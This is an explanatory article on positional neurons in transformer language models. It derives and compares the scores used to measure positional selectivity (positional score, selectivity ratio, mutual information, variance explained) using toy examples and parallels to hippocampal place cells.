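# Positional neurons and features in transformer models, and how positional selectivity is measured

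## What is a positional neuron, and how does position get into a transformer?

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token computes the probability of every possible next token. Much of the computation happens in small units called neurons, each of which produces a single number per token. Most of the neurons that researchers have managed to describe respond to something in the text, such as a word, a topic, or a point of grammar. A positional neuron instead responds to the token's place in the sequence. It might be active on tokens 300 to 500 of every input and inactive elsewhere, whether the input is an encyclopedia article or a computer program.

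Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found positional neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They define these as neurons whose activation depends largely or wholly on position, and little or not at all on the text. Such neurons don't fit the usual account of feed-forward layers, which treats each neuron as a small memory that responds to a pattern in the text and then shifts the prediction toward certain next words.

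### One token's path through a block

A transformer uses a lookup table to turn each token, such as "weather", into a vector called an embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 blocks, each with two parts.

The attention part brings in information from other tokens. It computes a weight for "weather" and for each token before it, then adds up vectors derived from those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward or FFN layer, then processes each token separately.

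Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the token's residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the input embedding and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of attention and of the MLP layer in block $i$. After the last block the model converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

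The neurons are inside the MLP layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give its formula for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}.$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream after a rescaling step, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{in}$ and $b_{out}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Neuron $j$ corresponds to one row of $W_{in}$ and one column of $W_{out}$. Its activation, $\sigma(w_{in}^{j}\cdot x + b_{in}^{j})$, measures how well the residual stream matches the row. The layer multiplies the neuron's column of $W_{out}$, which is the same for every input, by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers,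 or 98,304 in all.

Voita and colleagues found a neuron in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model that activates on "weather" and its capitalized variants. Its output column raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers the score of "weather" itself.

The choice of $\sigma$ affects how to count a neuron's firings. OPT uses ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron has fired if its activation is not zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An input of 1 gives 0.84, an input of −1 gives −0.16, and an input of −3 gives about −0.004. A GELU neuron therefore nearly always adds at least a small multiple of its column, and researchers have to choose a cutoff for firing. Gurnee and colleagues count activations greater than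 zero.

Newer models such as Llama and Qwen add a gate, which makes a neuron's activation the product of two numbers. Each number comes from its own row of input weights, and only one passes through a nonlinear function. The activation can take large positive or negative values, and a negative activation adds the output column with its sign reversed. Some authors treat the positive and negative sides as separate units and call them poles.

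### Why the model needs information about order

Attention adds up contributions from other tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Without any information about position, the first attention layer computes the same output for the question mark in "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man bite the dog?", because the same tokens precede it. The MLP layer can't recover the order, since it processes one token at a time. Designers have dealt with this in four ways.

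The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sinusoidal embeddings. For position $k$ the designers compute a vector whose entries are sines and cosines of $k$ at many different wavelengths,

$$p_{k,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{k}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad p_{k,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{k}{10000^{2i/d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of the vector, and the model adds it to the token's embedding. No training goes into these vectors.

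OPT and GPT-2 replace the formula with a table. Each position up to the maximum input length (2,048 tokens in OPT, 1,024 in GPT-2) has a vector of its own, and training sets its entries along with the rest of the model's weights. These are learned absolute position embeddings. With them it is easy to see how an MLP neuron could come to follow position. The residual stream starts as $t + p_k$, the token's vector plus the position's vector. Leaving aside attention and the rescaling step, the neuron's input is

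$$w_{in}\cdot t + w_{in}\cdot p_k + b_{in}.$$

If the row $w_{in}$ is nearly perpendicular to the token vectors but not to the position vectors, the first term is close to zero for every token, so the activation depends almost entirely on $k$.

Llama and Google's Gemma use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which add no position vector to the input. "Weather" enters the residual stream as the same vector whether it is token 5 or token 5,000. RoPE instead changes the query, from the token that receives information, and the key, from the token that supplies it. The dot product of these two vectors determines the attention weight. RoPE divides each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Moving both tokens by the same number of positions rotates both vectors equally and leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the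 dot product for tokens $m$ and $n$ only through the distance $m - n$. Some MLP neurons in these models still track position, even though their input contains no position vector.

The last option is to supply no positional information. Position can still affect what attention computes in a typical language model, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. For example, token 300 has 299 predecessors, while token 3 has two. Training can make use of this difference.

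A sinusoidal embedding is a formula for encoding position that a model's designers choose before training, whereas sinusoidal tuning is a pattern observed in a trained neuron, whose activation rises and falls in waves as position increases. A model can have either without the other. OPT and GPT-2 don't use a sinusoidal formula, so any waves in their neurons' activations arose during training.

### Tuning curves

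Write $a(x,k)$ for a neuron's activation at position $k$ of text $x$. For most neurons this quantity swings widely from one text to the next and has little to do with $k$. The standard way to isolate the effect of position is to run the model on many texts, line them up by position, and average over the texts at each position:

$$\bar a(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i,k).$$

The plot of $\bar a(k)$ against $k$ is the neuron's tuning curve. The term comes from neuroscience, where it describes a nerve cell's average response to each value of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen. For ReLU neurons, Voita and colleagues use a simpler version, the firing frequency, which is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $k$. If a neuron fires at token 400 in 980 of 1,000 texts and at token 600 in 10 of them, its firing frequency is 0.98 at token 400 and 0.01 at token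 600. The "weather" neuron's curve is nearly flat, because the word is about as likely to appear at token 400 as at token 600.

A neuron whose mean activation varies with position is not necessarily positional, because the mean hides how much its activation varies between texts. A neuron that activates at 0.5 in every text has the same mean as one that activates at 5 in one text out of ten, but only the first follows position alone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore draw a band of one standard deviation around the mean when they plot the activation of GPT-2 neurons against position. Voita and colleagues check whether the curve keeps its shape across Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. If it does, vocabulary and subject matter are unlikely to explain it. Neurons also differ in how strongly they depend on position. Some OPT neurons switch cleanly on and off at fixed positions whatever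 the text, while others only fire more often in some ranges than in others, so any list of positional neurons depends on a chosen threshold.

A token's position can be absolute, meaning its distance from the start of the input, or boundary-relative, meaning its distance from the last start of a sentence, paragraph or line. If each word and full stop is one token, "was" in "The ferry left. It was late." is token 6 of the input and token 2 of its sentence. Adding "Snow fell." to the front makes "was" token 9 of the input but leaves it token 2 of its sentence. This would change the response of a neuron that follows absolute position, but not of one that follows boundary-relative position. Models do represent boundary-relative quantities. For example, *the world inside neural networks*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, includes the count of characters in a line of text among the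 things that models encode along smooth curves. Averaging a neuron's activations by absolute position will mostly miss boundary-relative selectivity, because sentences and lines begin at different places in different texts.

### Neurons and features

For several years, many interpretability researchers ignored individual neurons because these neurons often fire on inputs with no evident connection, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

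The remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and then tries to rebuild $x$ as a sum of fixed directions from a dictionary, with the entries of $f$ as the multipliers. The dictionary is much longer than $x$, often eight times as long or more, and training pushes all but a few entries of $f$ to zero for any given token. Each dictionary direction together with its entry in $f$ is a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so it has a tuning curve too, and the idea of a positional feature carries over without change. An SAE has costs that a neuron does not. Its reconstruction is never exact, and the part it leaves out has no interpretation. Someone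 also has to train it, for each model and each layer of interest.

In 2026, Arora and colleagues renewed the case for neurons by comparing them with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". They looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for this preference. They tested each set by holding every unit outside it at its average activation and measuring how much of the preference survived, then doing the same with the units inside it. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using individual neuron activations instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE features, and roughly 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference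 almost perfectly. The task is narrow and built from sentence templates, but the comparison also held up in two Gemma 2 models.

Several larger claims followed that autumn. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a Goodfire essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the new estimate as about 70% of a random sample of 500. The tools and the standard both changed in between, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues give firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026).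 In another Qwen model, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised prediction error by only 2.9%. They also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the fourth Gospel, and its output is "John" in both cases (the program is John the Ripper). In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

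Not everyone accepts the revision. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits research series, still treats the neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

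Disagreements about whether a neuron is polysemantic are often about whether the texts that activate it have something in common. Positional neurons are an unusual case. The passages that most strongly activate a neuron tuned to positions 300 to 500 may share no word, topic or grammatical form, so someone who reads only the passages could easily call the neuron polysemantic. But a plot of its activation against position shows a pattern that fits in a one-line description. Because the position of every token is known exactly, that description can be checked with arithmetic, without judging which meanings are related.

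## How is a neuron scored by its mean activation at each position?

Most positional neurons are easy to spot in a plot of activation against position, called a tuning curve, but GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, too many to inspect by eye. Researchers instead reduce each tuning curve to a single score, sort the neurons by it, and look at the plots near the top of the list, so the choice of score determines which neurons they examine.

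### From activations to a curve

To compute a neuron's tuning curve, a researcher can arrange its activations in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each position. The average of column $k$ is $\bar a(k)$. Each text has exactly one token at position $k$, so averaging over texts is the same as averaging over the tokens at that position.

Every text should be long enough to cover every position being scored. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens, the maximum OPT accepts. If lengths vary, only the long texts contribute to the means at late positions, so a neuron that responds to legal language could appear to prefer late positions because court judgments are long.

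The rows have averages too. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used both kinds of average to split up the vectors that pass between a model's layers. For a single neuron, the same split is

$$a(x_i,k) = \mu + p_k + c_i + r_{i,k}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $p_k$ is column $k$'s average minus $\mu$, $c_i$ is row $i$'s average minus $\mu$, and $r_{i,k}$ is the remainder. The tuning curve is $\mu + p_k$. Its shape depends only on $p_k$, but its height also depends on $\mu$, the neuron's general level of activity. Most of the problems with the scores below come from $\mu$.

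Song and Zhong found that on web text, the size of the positional part relative to the whole, averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotary embeddings.

### The positional score

The simplest way to reduce the curve to a number is to take its highest point:

$$S = \max_k \bar a(k).$$

This is the positional score. In 2024 researchers used it to rank the features of a sparse autoencoder that they studied at the input to GPT-2 small's first block. At that point in the model they could do without a sample of texts. The residual stream there is one token vector plus one position vector, so they could compute the activation $f(t,k)$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$ at every position $k$, and average over the whole vocabulary:

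$$S = \max_k \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} f(t,k).$$

Averaging over tokens gives low scores to units that respond only to particular tokens. Such units are common. Voita and colleagues counted 5,351 token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, meaning neurons for which a group of at most five tokens accounts for at least 95% of the activations, and which fire at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. Token detectors can have very high activations, so ranking by maximum activation would put many of them at the top. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a feature with an activation of 40 on one token and 0 on all the others averages 40/50,257, or about 0.0008, at every position. A feature with an activation of only 1 on every token at positions 300 to 500 has a positional score of 1.

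Averaging over real text gives a different result, because real text does not use all tokens equally often. If "the" makes up 4% of the tokens in a sample, a detector that fires at 40 on "the" has a mean of 1.6 at every position. This is about 2,000 times its mean under the uniform average, and higher than the mean of the feature for positions 300 to 500.

Some tokens are also more common at certain positions. Python files often begin with the word "import", so on a sample of code, a neuron that detects this word has a higher mean activation at the first positions, even if position doesn't affect it. The uniform average removes this effect by pairing every token with every position.

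After the first attention layer, though, a token's residual stream depends on all the tokens before it. There are too many possible sequences to enumerate, so researchers have to sample texts or feed the model random tokens. Song and Zhong tried random tokens on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and found that the positional part kept much the same smooth shape as on ordinary text. In BLOOM, at least, the shape therefore can't be a by-product of which words tend to come early in a document.

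Whichever average one uses, the positional score has a basic flaw because it detects whether a unit fires regardless of the token, rather than whether its activation depends on position. A feature that fires at 1 on every token at every position carries no information about position, yet it scores 1, just like the feature for positions 300 to 500. Averaging only removes units that fire on few tokens.

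This matters less for sparse autoencoder features than for neurons, because training pushes most features to be off on most tokens. Some features are still on for a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies these features, only one class of which tracks position. A high mean doesn't distinguish that class from the others, and the paper looks at the correlation between activation and position instead.

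### The selectivity ratio

An obvious repair is to compare the peak with the rest of the curve. The selectivity ratio divides the highest point by the average over all $T$ positions:

$$R = \frac{\max_k \bar a(k)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\bar a(k)} = 1 + \frac{\max_k p_k}{\mu}.$$

A flat curve has a ratio of 1. If a neuron is equally active over some fraction of the positions and inactive elsewhere, its ratio is one divided by that fraction, so a neuron active over a tenth of the positions has a ratio of 10.

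Neuroscientists have long used this ratio for place cells, which are nerve cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Evidence for spatially-responsive neurons in the rostral thalamus* traces the ratio to work by Skaggs and colleagues. In *Calbindin-Expressing CA1 Pyramidal Neurons Encode Spatial Information More Efficiently*, Gu, Ren and colleagues (2023) recorded such cells while mice ran along a U-shaped track. They divided the track into one-centimetre bins and calculated a tuning curve by dividing the number of spikes in each bin by the time the mouse spent there. The selectivity was the maximum rate divided by the average rate.

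Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) applied the ratio to image models in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. These models split an image into a grid of patches, here 14 by 14, and treat each patch as a token. They measured a feature's row selectivity by dividing its mean activation in its most active row by its mean activation over the whole grid. They describe a value of 1 as uniform and a value above about 6 as concentrated.

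The cutoff of 6 is specific to that grid, which has 14 rows. A feature active in only one row has a ratio of 14, and one equally active in two rows has a ratio of 7, so the cutoff admits features active in about two rows or fewer. On a text of 2,048 tokens, the highest possible ratio would be 2,048, and the same cutoff would admit a neuron equally active at 340 positions.

The ratio can also be misleading when activations are negative. GPT-2's GELU neurons have slightly negative activations when they are off. Suppose one has an activation of 1 at an eighth of the positions and −0.14 at the rest. Its average is 0.0025 and its ratio is 400. If the −0.14 becomes −0.15, the average is −0.00625 and the ratio is −160. Setting negative activations to zero before averaging avoids the problem and gives a ratio of 8 in both cases.

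### Four toy neurons

Four hypothetical neurons illustrate how the two scores behave on inputs of 2,048 positions. The activations of neurons A, C and D depend only on position, while neuron B's activation is independent of position.

| Neuron | Activation | Mean over all positions | Positional score | Selectivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 at positions 513 to 1,024, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
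| B | 2 on a random half of tokens at every position, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 at positions 1 to 10, otherwise 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 205 |
| D | 2 + sin(2π·pos/512) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The positional score doesn't distinguish A, B and C, so any cutoff that includes A and C also includes B, the one neuron that should fail. D ranks first for the wrong reason, since 2 of its 3 points come from a constant baseline. A neuron with a constant activation of 3 would get the same score.

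The positional score also depends on the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activations. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the model's computation unchanged but makes the neuron's positional score ten times higher. Sparse autoencoders are less affected because their designers often fix every dictionary direction at length 1.

The selectivity ratio doesn't change when activations are rescaled, and it correctly gives B the lowest possible value, but its values for A, C and D are misleading. C's ratio is about fifty times A's, though position completely determines both neurons' activations, because the ratio measures how narrow a neuron's range is and C's range is only ten tokens long. The ratio also depends on the input length and bin size the researcher chooses. Cutting the input to 1,024 tokens lowers C's ratio to 102 and A's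 to 2. Keeping all 2,048 tokens but averaging over bins of 64 positions to get a smoother curve lowers C's ratio to 32, the number of bins, and leaves A's at 4.

The ratio fails more seriously for D. D's activation is an exact function of position, with four full waves over the input, but its ratio is only 1.5 because the waves are added to a high baseline. With a baseline of 10 instead of 2, the ratio would be 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from B's 1 in a finite sample. A cutoff of 6 would reject A and D and keep only C.

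A baseline can hide the waves in a score based on the whole curve, as it does in one based on the peak. Gu and colleagues also report sparsity, the square of the average rate divided by the average of the squared rates, which estimates the fraction of the track where a cell is active. It gives 0.25 for A and 0.005 for C, both correct, but D's baseline raises its score to 0.89, close to B's score of 1.

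Subtracting the average instead of dividing by it removes the baseline. Mannes and colleagues shortlisted features for each image position by their mean activation at that position minus their mean activation elsewhere. The largest difference is about 0.75 for A, 0 for B, and 1 for both C and D, which puts the four neurons in a sensible order. Rescaling a neuron still changes the difference, so it works best for comparing units whose activations are on a common scale.

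### The spread around the curve

All of these scores use only the averages, so they miss any variation between texts. For example, suppose a variant of A fires at 2, but only on a random half of the tokens in positions 513 to 1,024. Its mean there is still 1, so its curve, positional score and ratio are the same as A's.

The standard deviation at each position shows the difference:

$$s(k) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i,k)-\bar a(k)\big)^2}.$$

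The spread is zero at every position for A, while for the variant it is 1 inside the range and zero outside. In a plot with a shaded band, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, A would appear as a line with no band, and the variant as a line with a wide band inside the range. B would appear as a flat line with a band of constant width. The line shows whether mean activation depends on position, and the width of the band shows how much activation varies for other reasons.

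The band doesn't show whether a neuron's activity depends on the text. A neuron that fires at 2 on every token of the range in half of the texts, and never in the others, has the same mean and the same band as the variant of A. Only the row averages, Song and Zhong's $c_i$, distinguish the two. The neuron that fires in half of the texts might, for example, be a positional neuron that fires only in computer code.

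Neuroscientists have found that accounting for variation in a cell's firing changes which cells they count as place cells. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* (Zhang, Donoghue et al., 2026) compared two common tests. Rodent studies mostly use spatial information, a score that mainly reflects the contrast between a cell's peak and average firing rates. Human studies mostly use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between places with the variation between visits to the same place, and so favors cells that fire consistently.

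Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on recordings from rats. Both tests classified 69.4% of the neurons as place cells, ANOVA alone classified another 14.1%, and spatial information alone another 4.6%. In human recordings, only 0.34% of cells passed a spatial information cutoff of 0.5 bits per spike, which several of the rodent studies use. Like D, many human cells respond to place weakly compared with their usual activity but consistently from one visit to the next.

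### Noise and the first token

The highest point of a curve is sensitive to chance because it is the largest of 2,048 noisy averages. With 100 texts, B's estimated mean at each position varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the largest of the 2,048 estimates will typically be about 1.3.

The problem is much worse for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 40 on one token in a thousand, regardless of position, and 0 otherwise. Its true mean activation is 0.04 at every position. In a sample of 100 texts, however, there will almost certainly be some position where it fires in two of them, which gives a peak of 0.8 and a ratio of 20. That is five times the score of A, even though this neuron doesn't depend on position. With 10,000 texts, its ratio is still a little over 2.

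*Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv, 2022) documented this kind of error in recordings from mice. The researchers shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, which removed its relationship to the mouse's position. The shifted data still gave spatial information scores above zero, and these were highest for short recordings and for cells that rarely fired. Subtracting the shifted score from the real one overcorrected when data were scarce.

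The shift is still useful as a test. Zhang and colleagues compared each cell's score with its scores on 1,000 shuffled versions of its own data, and kept the cell if a score that high would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A researcher can do the same with a language model by rotating each row of the activation table by a random number of positions. After the rotation, A's ratio will drop from 4 to well below 2, but the rare-token neuron will still score about 20, which shows that its high score doesn't come from a preference for certain positions.

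The first token needs separate treatment because many pipelines start every text with the same special token, BOS (beginning of sequence). With only one token at that position, averaging over tokens does nothing, and no statistic can show whether a neuron responds to the token or to its position. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to BOS in their GPT-2 models. On a 2,048-token input, a neuron that fires only at the first position has a ratio of 2,048, the highest possible.

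The first position stands out even in averages over many features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post on sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, plots average feature activation a second time without the first token because the value there is so much higher than elsewhere. The usual remedy is to drop the first position before taking the maximum, but this doesn't rule out the "import" neuron, whose bump extends over the first several tokens of a code file. Rotating the rows doesn't rule it out either, since the bump is not due to chance.

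## What do mutual information, variance explained and rank correlation measure?

The positional score and the selectivity ratio both depend on the highest point of the tuning curve, which makes them sensitive to noise and to a neuron's baseline. Mutual information, variance explained and rank correlation use the whole curve. Given enough data, all three are zero for a neuron whose activation is independent of position. They detect different kinds of dependence, so a neuron can score the maximum on one and zero on another.

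### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a random token's position reduces, on average, your uncertainty about whether a neuron fires on it. Neuron A from the previous section fires at every position from 513 to 1,024 and nowhere else, so the position removes all of the uncertainty. It removes none for neuron B, which fires on a random half of all tokens.

Voita and colleagues used it to find positional neurons in OPT. For each token of their 2,048-token texts, they recorded only whether the neuron fired. The standard definition, for a neuron that is either on or off and a position $k$ between 1 and $T$, is

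$$I(\mathrm{act},\mathrm{pos})=\sum_{a\in\{\mathrm{on},\,\mathrm{off}\}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{T}p(k)\,p(a\mid k)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid k)}{p(a)}.$$

The logarithm compares how common a state is at position $k$ with how common it is overall, and is zero if the two are equal.

Two substitutions make this easy to compute. All the texts have the same length, so every position occurs equally often and $p(k)=1/T$. The probability that the neuron is on at position $k$ is its firing frequency there, $f_k$, and the probability that it is off is $1-f_k$. With $f$ for the average of $f_k$ over all positions, the score becomes

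$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\left[f_k\log\frac{f_k}{f}+(1-f_k)\log\frac{1-f_k}{1-f}\right],$$

where $0\log 0$ counts as 0. Anyone who follows the derivation in the 2023 preprint will find that Voita and colleagues print $1/p(k)$ instead of $p(k)$ in its first line, which would make the score $T^2$ times too large. This is a misprint. The lines that follow are right, and the version published in 2024 has the correct factor.

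For neuron A, $f$ is 0.25. With natural logarithms, the bracket equals $\log(1/0.25)$, or 1.386, at the quarter of positions where A fires, and $\log(1/0.75)$, or 0.288, at the rest. The weighted average is 0.56 nats, or 0.81 bits after dividing by 0.693.

### The ceiling on the score

Splitting each logarithm into two and collecting terms gives a more revealing form:

$$I=H(f)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}H(f_k),\qquad H(f)=-f\log f-(1-f)\log(1-f).$$

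$H(f)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $f$, which measures how uncertain the event is. It is zero when $f$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.693 nats, or one bit, when $f$ is one half. The first term is the uncertainty before learning the position, and the second is the average uncertainty afterwards.

The score can't exceed $H(f)$ because the second term can't be negative. A perfect detector, with $f_k$ equal to 0 or 1 at every position, scores exactly $H(f)$, so its score depends only on the fraction of positions where it fires.

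Voita and colleagues keep neurons with a score above 0.05. They don't state the base of the logarithm in either version of the paper. If the score is in nats, a neuron that fires on every token of one range and nowhere else must cover at least 18 of the 2,048 positions, because 17 positions give only 0.048. If it is in bits, 12 positions are enough. Common numerical libraries use the natural logarithm by default, so 18 is more likely. This minimum is about 0.9% of the input length, so five positions would be enough on inputs of 512 tokens.

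A neuron that fires less reliably within its range has to cover more positions. One that fires on 90% of the tokens in its range needs 22 positions, and one that fires on half of them needs 52.

Voita and colleagues' search for positional neurons could have missed some of the neurons that prompted it. They began the search because, while counting "dead" neurons that never fire, they noticed some that fire only at a few of the first positions. Neuron C, which fires at the first ten positions, scores 0.031 nats or 0.045 bits, so it fails the cutoff whether they used nats or bits. A neuron that fires at the first five scores 0.017 nats.

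Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the neuron's state reveals about the token's position. C is off for 99.5% of tokens, and in that state it rules out only ten positions. Identifying one of 2,048 positions takes 11 bits, and C's state provides 0.045 bits on average. The low score is therefore right as a measure of how well C's state predicts position, but it doesn't show that position determines C's activation.

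Dividing $I$ by $H(f)$ gives the share of the uncertainty in $f$ that position removes, which is 100% for both A and C.

### Small samples

The formula requires the true firing frequencies, but a researcher only has estimates. Suppose B's true frequency is 0.5 at every position and she runs it on ten texts. It might fire six times at one position and three times at the next. The bracket in the formula is never negative, so these chance deviations add to the score instead of cancelling out.

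For a neuron whose firing has nothing to do with position, the expected score from $N$ tokens is roughly

$$\frac{T-1}{2N}=\frac{2047}{2N}\ \text{nats}.$$

With $M$ full-length texts this is very nearly $1/(2M)$. For ten texts that is 0.05, which equals the threshold. An exact calculation for B gives 0.053, so with ten texts B would probably pass as a positional neuron, as would most other neurons that fire on about half of all tokens. With 100 texts the expected score is 0.005.

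Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens, or about 2,400 full-length texts, for everything except the count of dead neurons. That is enough to reduce the bias to 0.0002. The positional analysis used only some of their sources, but even with a tenth of the data the bias would be 0.002, far below the threshold.

The approximation is too high for neurons that rarely fire. In the previous section, a neuron that responded to one token in a thousand had a selectivity ratio of 20 by chance in a sample of 100 texts. Its mutual information in such a sample is about 0.002 nats, and its ceiling, $H(0.001)$, is only 0.008. The ceiling that excludes C therefore also excludes the false positives that affect the selectivity ratio. Dividing by $H(f)$ makes false positives more likely again, because position would then appear to remove about 30% of this neuron's uncertainty. The normalized score needs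 much more data, and 10,000 texts would bring this figure below 1%.

With few texts, a researcher can also group positions into bins. Using 32 bins of 64 positions replaces $T-1$ with 31 in the bias formula, so even ten texts give a bias below 0.001. A's score doesn't change, because its range lines up with the bins, but C's score falls from 0.031 to 0.017.

### Deciding when a neuron is on

OPT's ReLU neurons are either on or off, but GPT-2's GELU neurons need a cutoff to define when they are on. Gurnee and colleagues followed the same procedure in GPT-2, computing the mutual information between activation and position, but they don't specify in the main text or appendix of their preprint how they divided activations for this score. Zero is the most plausible cutoff, since elsewhere in the paper they count activations above zero as firing.

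Zero is a sensible threshold because GELU multiplies its input by a positive number, so the output is positive exactly when the input is. Thresholding at zero therefore gives the same on/off pattern as a ReLU neuron with the same input.

The score can still depend heavily on the cutoff. Neuron D's activation oscillates around 2 and never falls below 1. With a cutoff at zero, the neuron is always on, so its firing frequency is 1 at every position and its score is 0. With a cutoff at 2, it is on for half of each wave and scores 0.69, almost the maximum. A GELU neuron whose input moves between −3 and −0.5 as position changes is always off with a cutoff at zero and also scores 0, because its activation stays between about −0.17 and −0.004.

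Sorting activations into several levels instead of two can avoid this problem, but it increases the bias. The bias grows in proportion to the number of levels minus one, so it is nine times as large with ten levels as with two.

Some data also violates the assumption that every position is equally common. Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, beginning-of-sequence and newline tokens when they correlated neurons across models. Filtering like this leaves some positions with fewer tokens than others, so $p(k)$ has to stay inside the sum.

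### Variance explained

Variance explained needs no cutoff at all. In the previous section's split of a neuron's activations, the variances of the position part $p_k$, the text part and the remainder add up to the total variance $\sigma^2$, so the share that belongs to position is

$$V=\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k p_k^2}{\sigma^2}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k s(k)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $s(k)$ is the standard deviation across texts at position $k$. The numerator in the first form is the variance of the tuning curve. The second form is 1 minus the share of variance that remains when the position is fixed.

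Gurnee and colleagues use a two-group version of this formula to test whether a yes-or-no label on each token, such as whether it contains a digit, explains a neuron. They wrote several hundred automatic tests that assign such labels. For each label, they compute how much the variance of the neuron's activation drops when the tokens are split by that label. Replacing the two groups with $T$ groups, one per position, gives $V$.

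The analysis of variance that neuroscientists run on human place cells uses the same quantities, but it tests whether differences between places are larger than chance would produce. With millions of tokens, even very small differences are statistically significant. $V$ measures how large the effect is, which is usually more useful to know about a neuron in a language model.

$V$ subtracts the mean and divides by the variance, so adding a constant to the activations or rescaling them doesn't change it. Position explains 100% of the variance of A, C and D, and none of B's. $V$ drops to 43% for the variant of A that has an activation of 2 on a random half of the tokens in its range.

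Large, rare activations can distort variance explained. Suppose a neuron fires on every token at positions 513 to 1,024, like A, but its activation is 40 on one in a hundred of those tokens and 1 on the others. Position still determines whether it fires, so its mutual information is still 0.56. But most of its variance comes from the occasional 40s, so $V$ is only 9%, and ranking neurons by variance explained would put it near the bottom of the positional ones.

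Chance also inflates $V$. When position has no effect, $V$ is on average about $1/M$ for $M$ texts, or 10% for ten texts and 1% for 100. Unlike the bias of mutual information, this bias is the same for neurons that fire rarely, provided their activations on different tokens are independent. The standard adjustment for the number of groups, called adjusted $R^2$ in regression, removes this bias.

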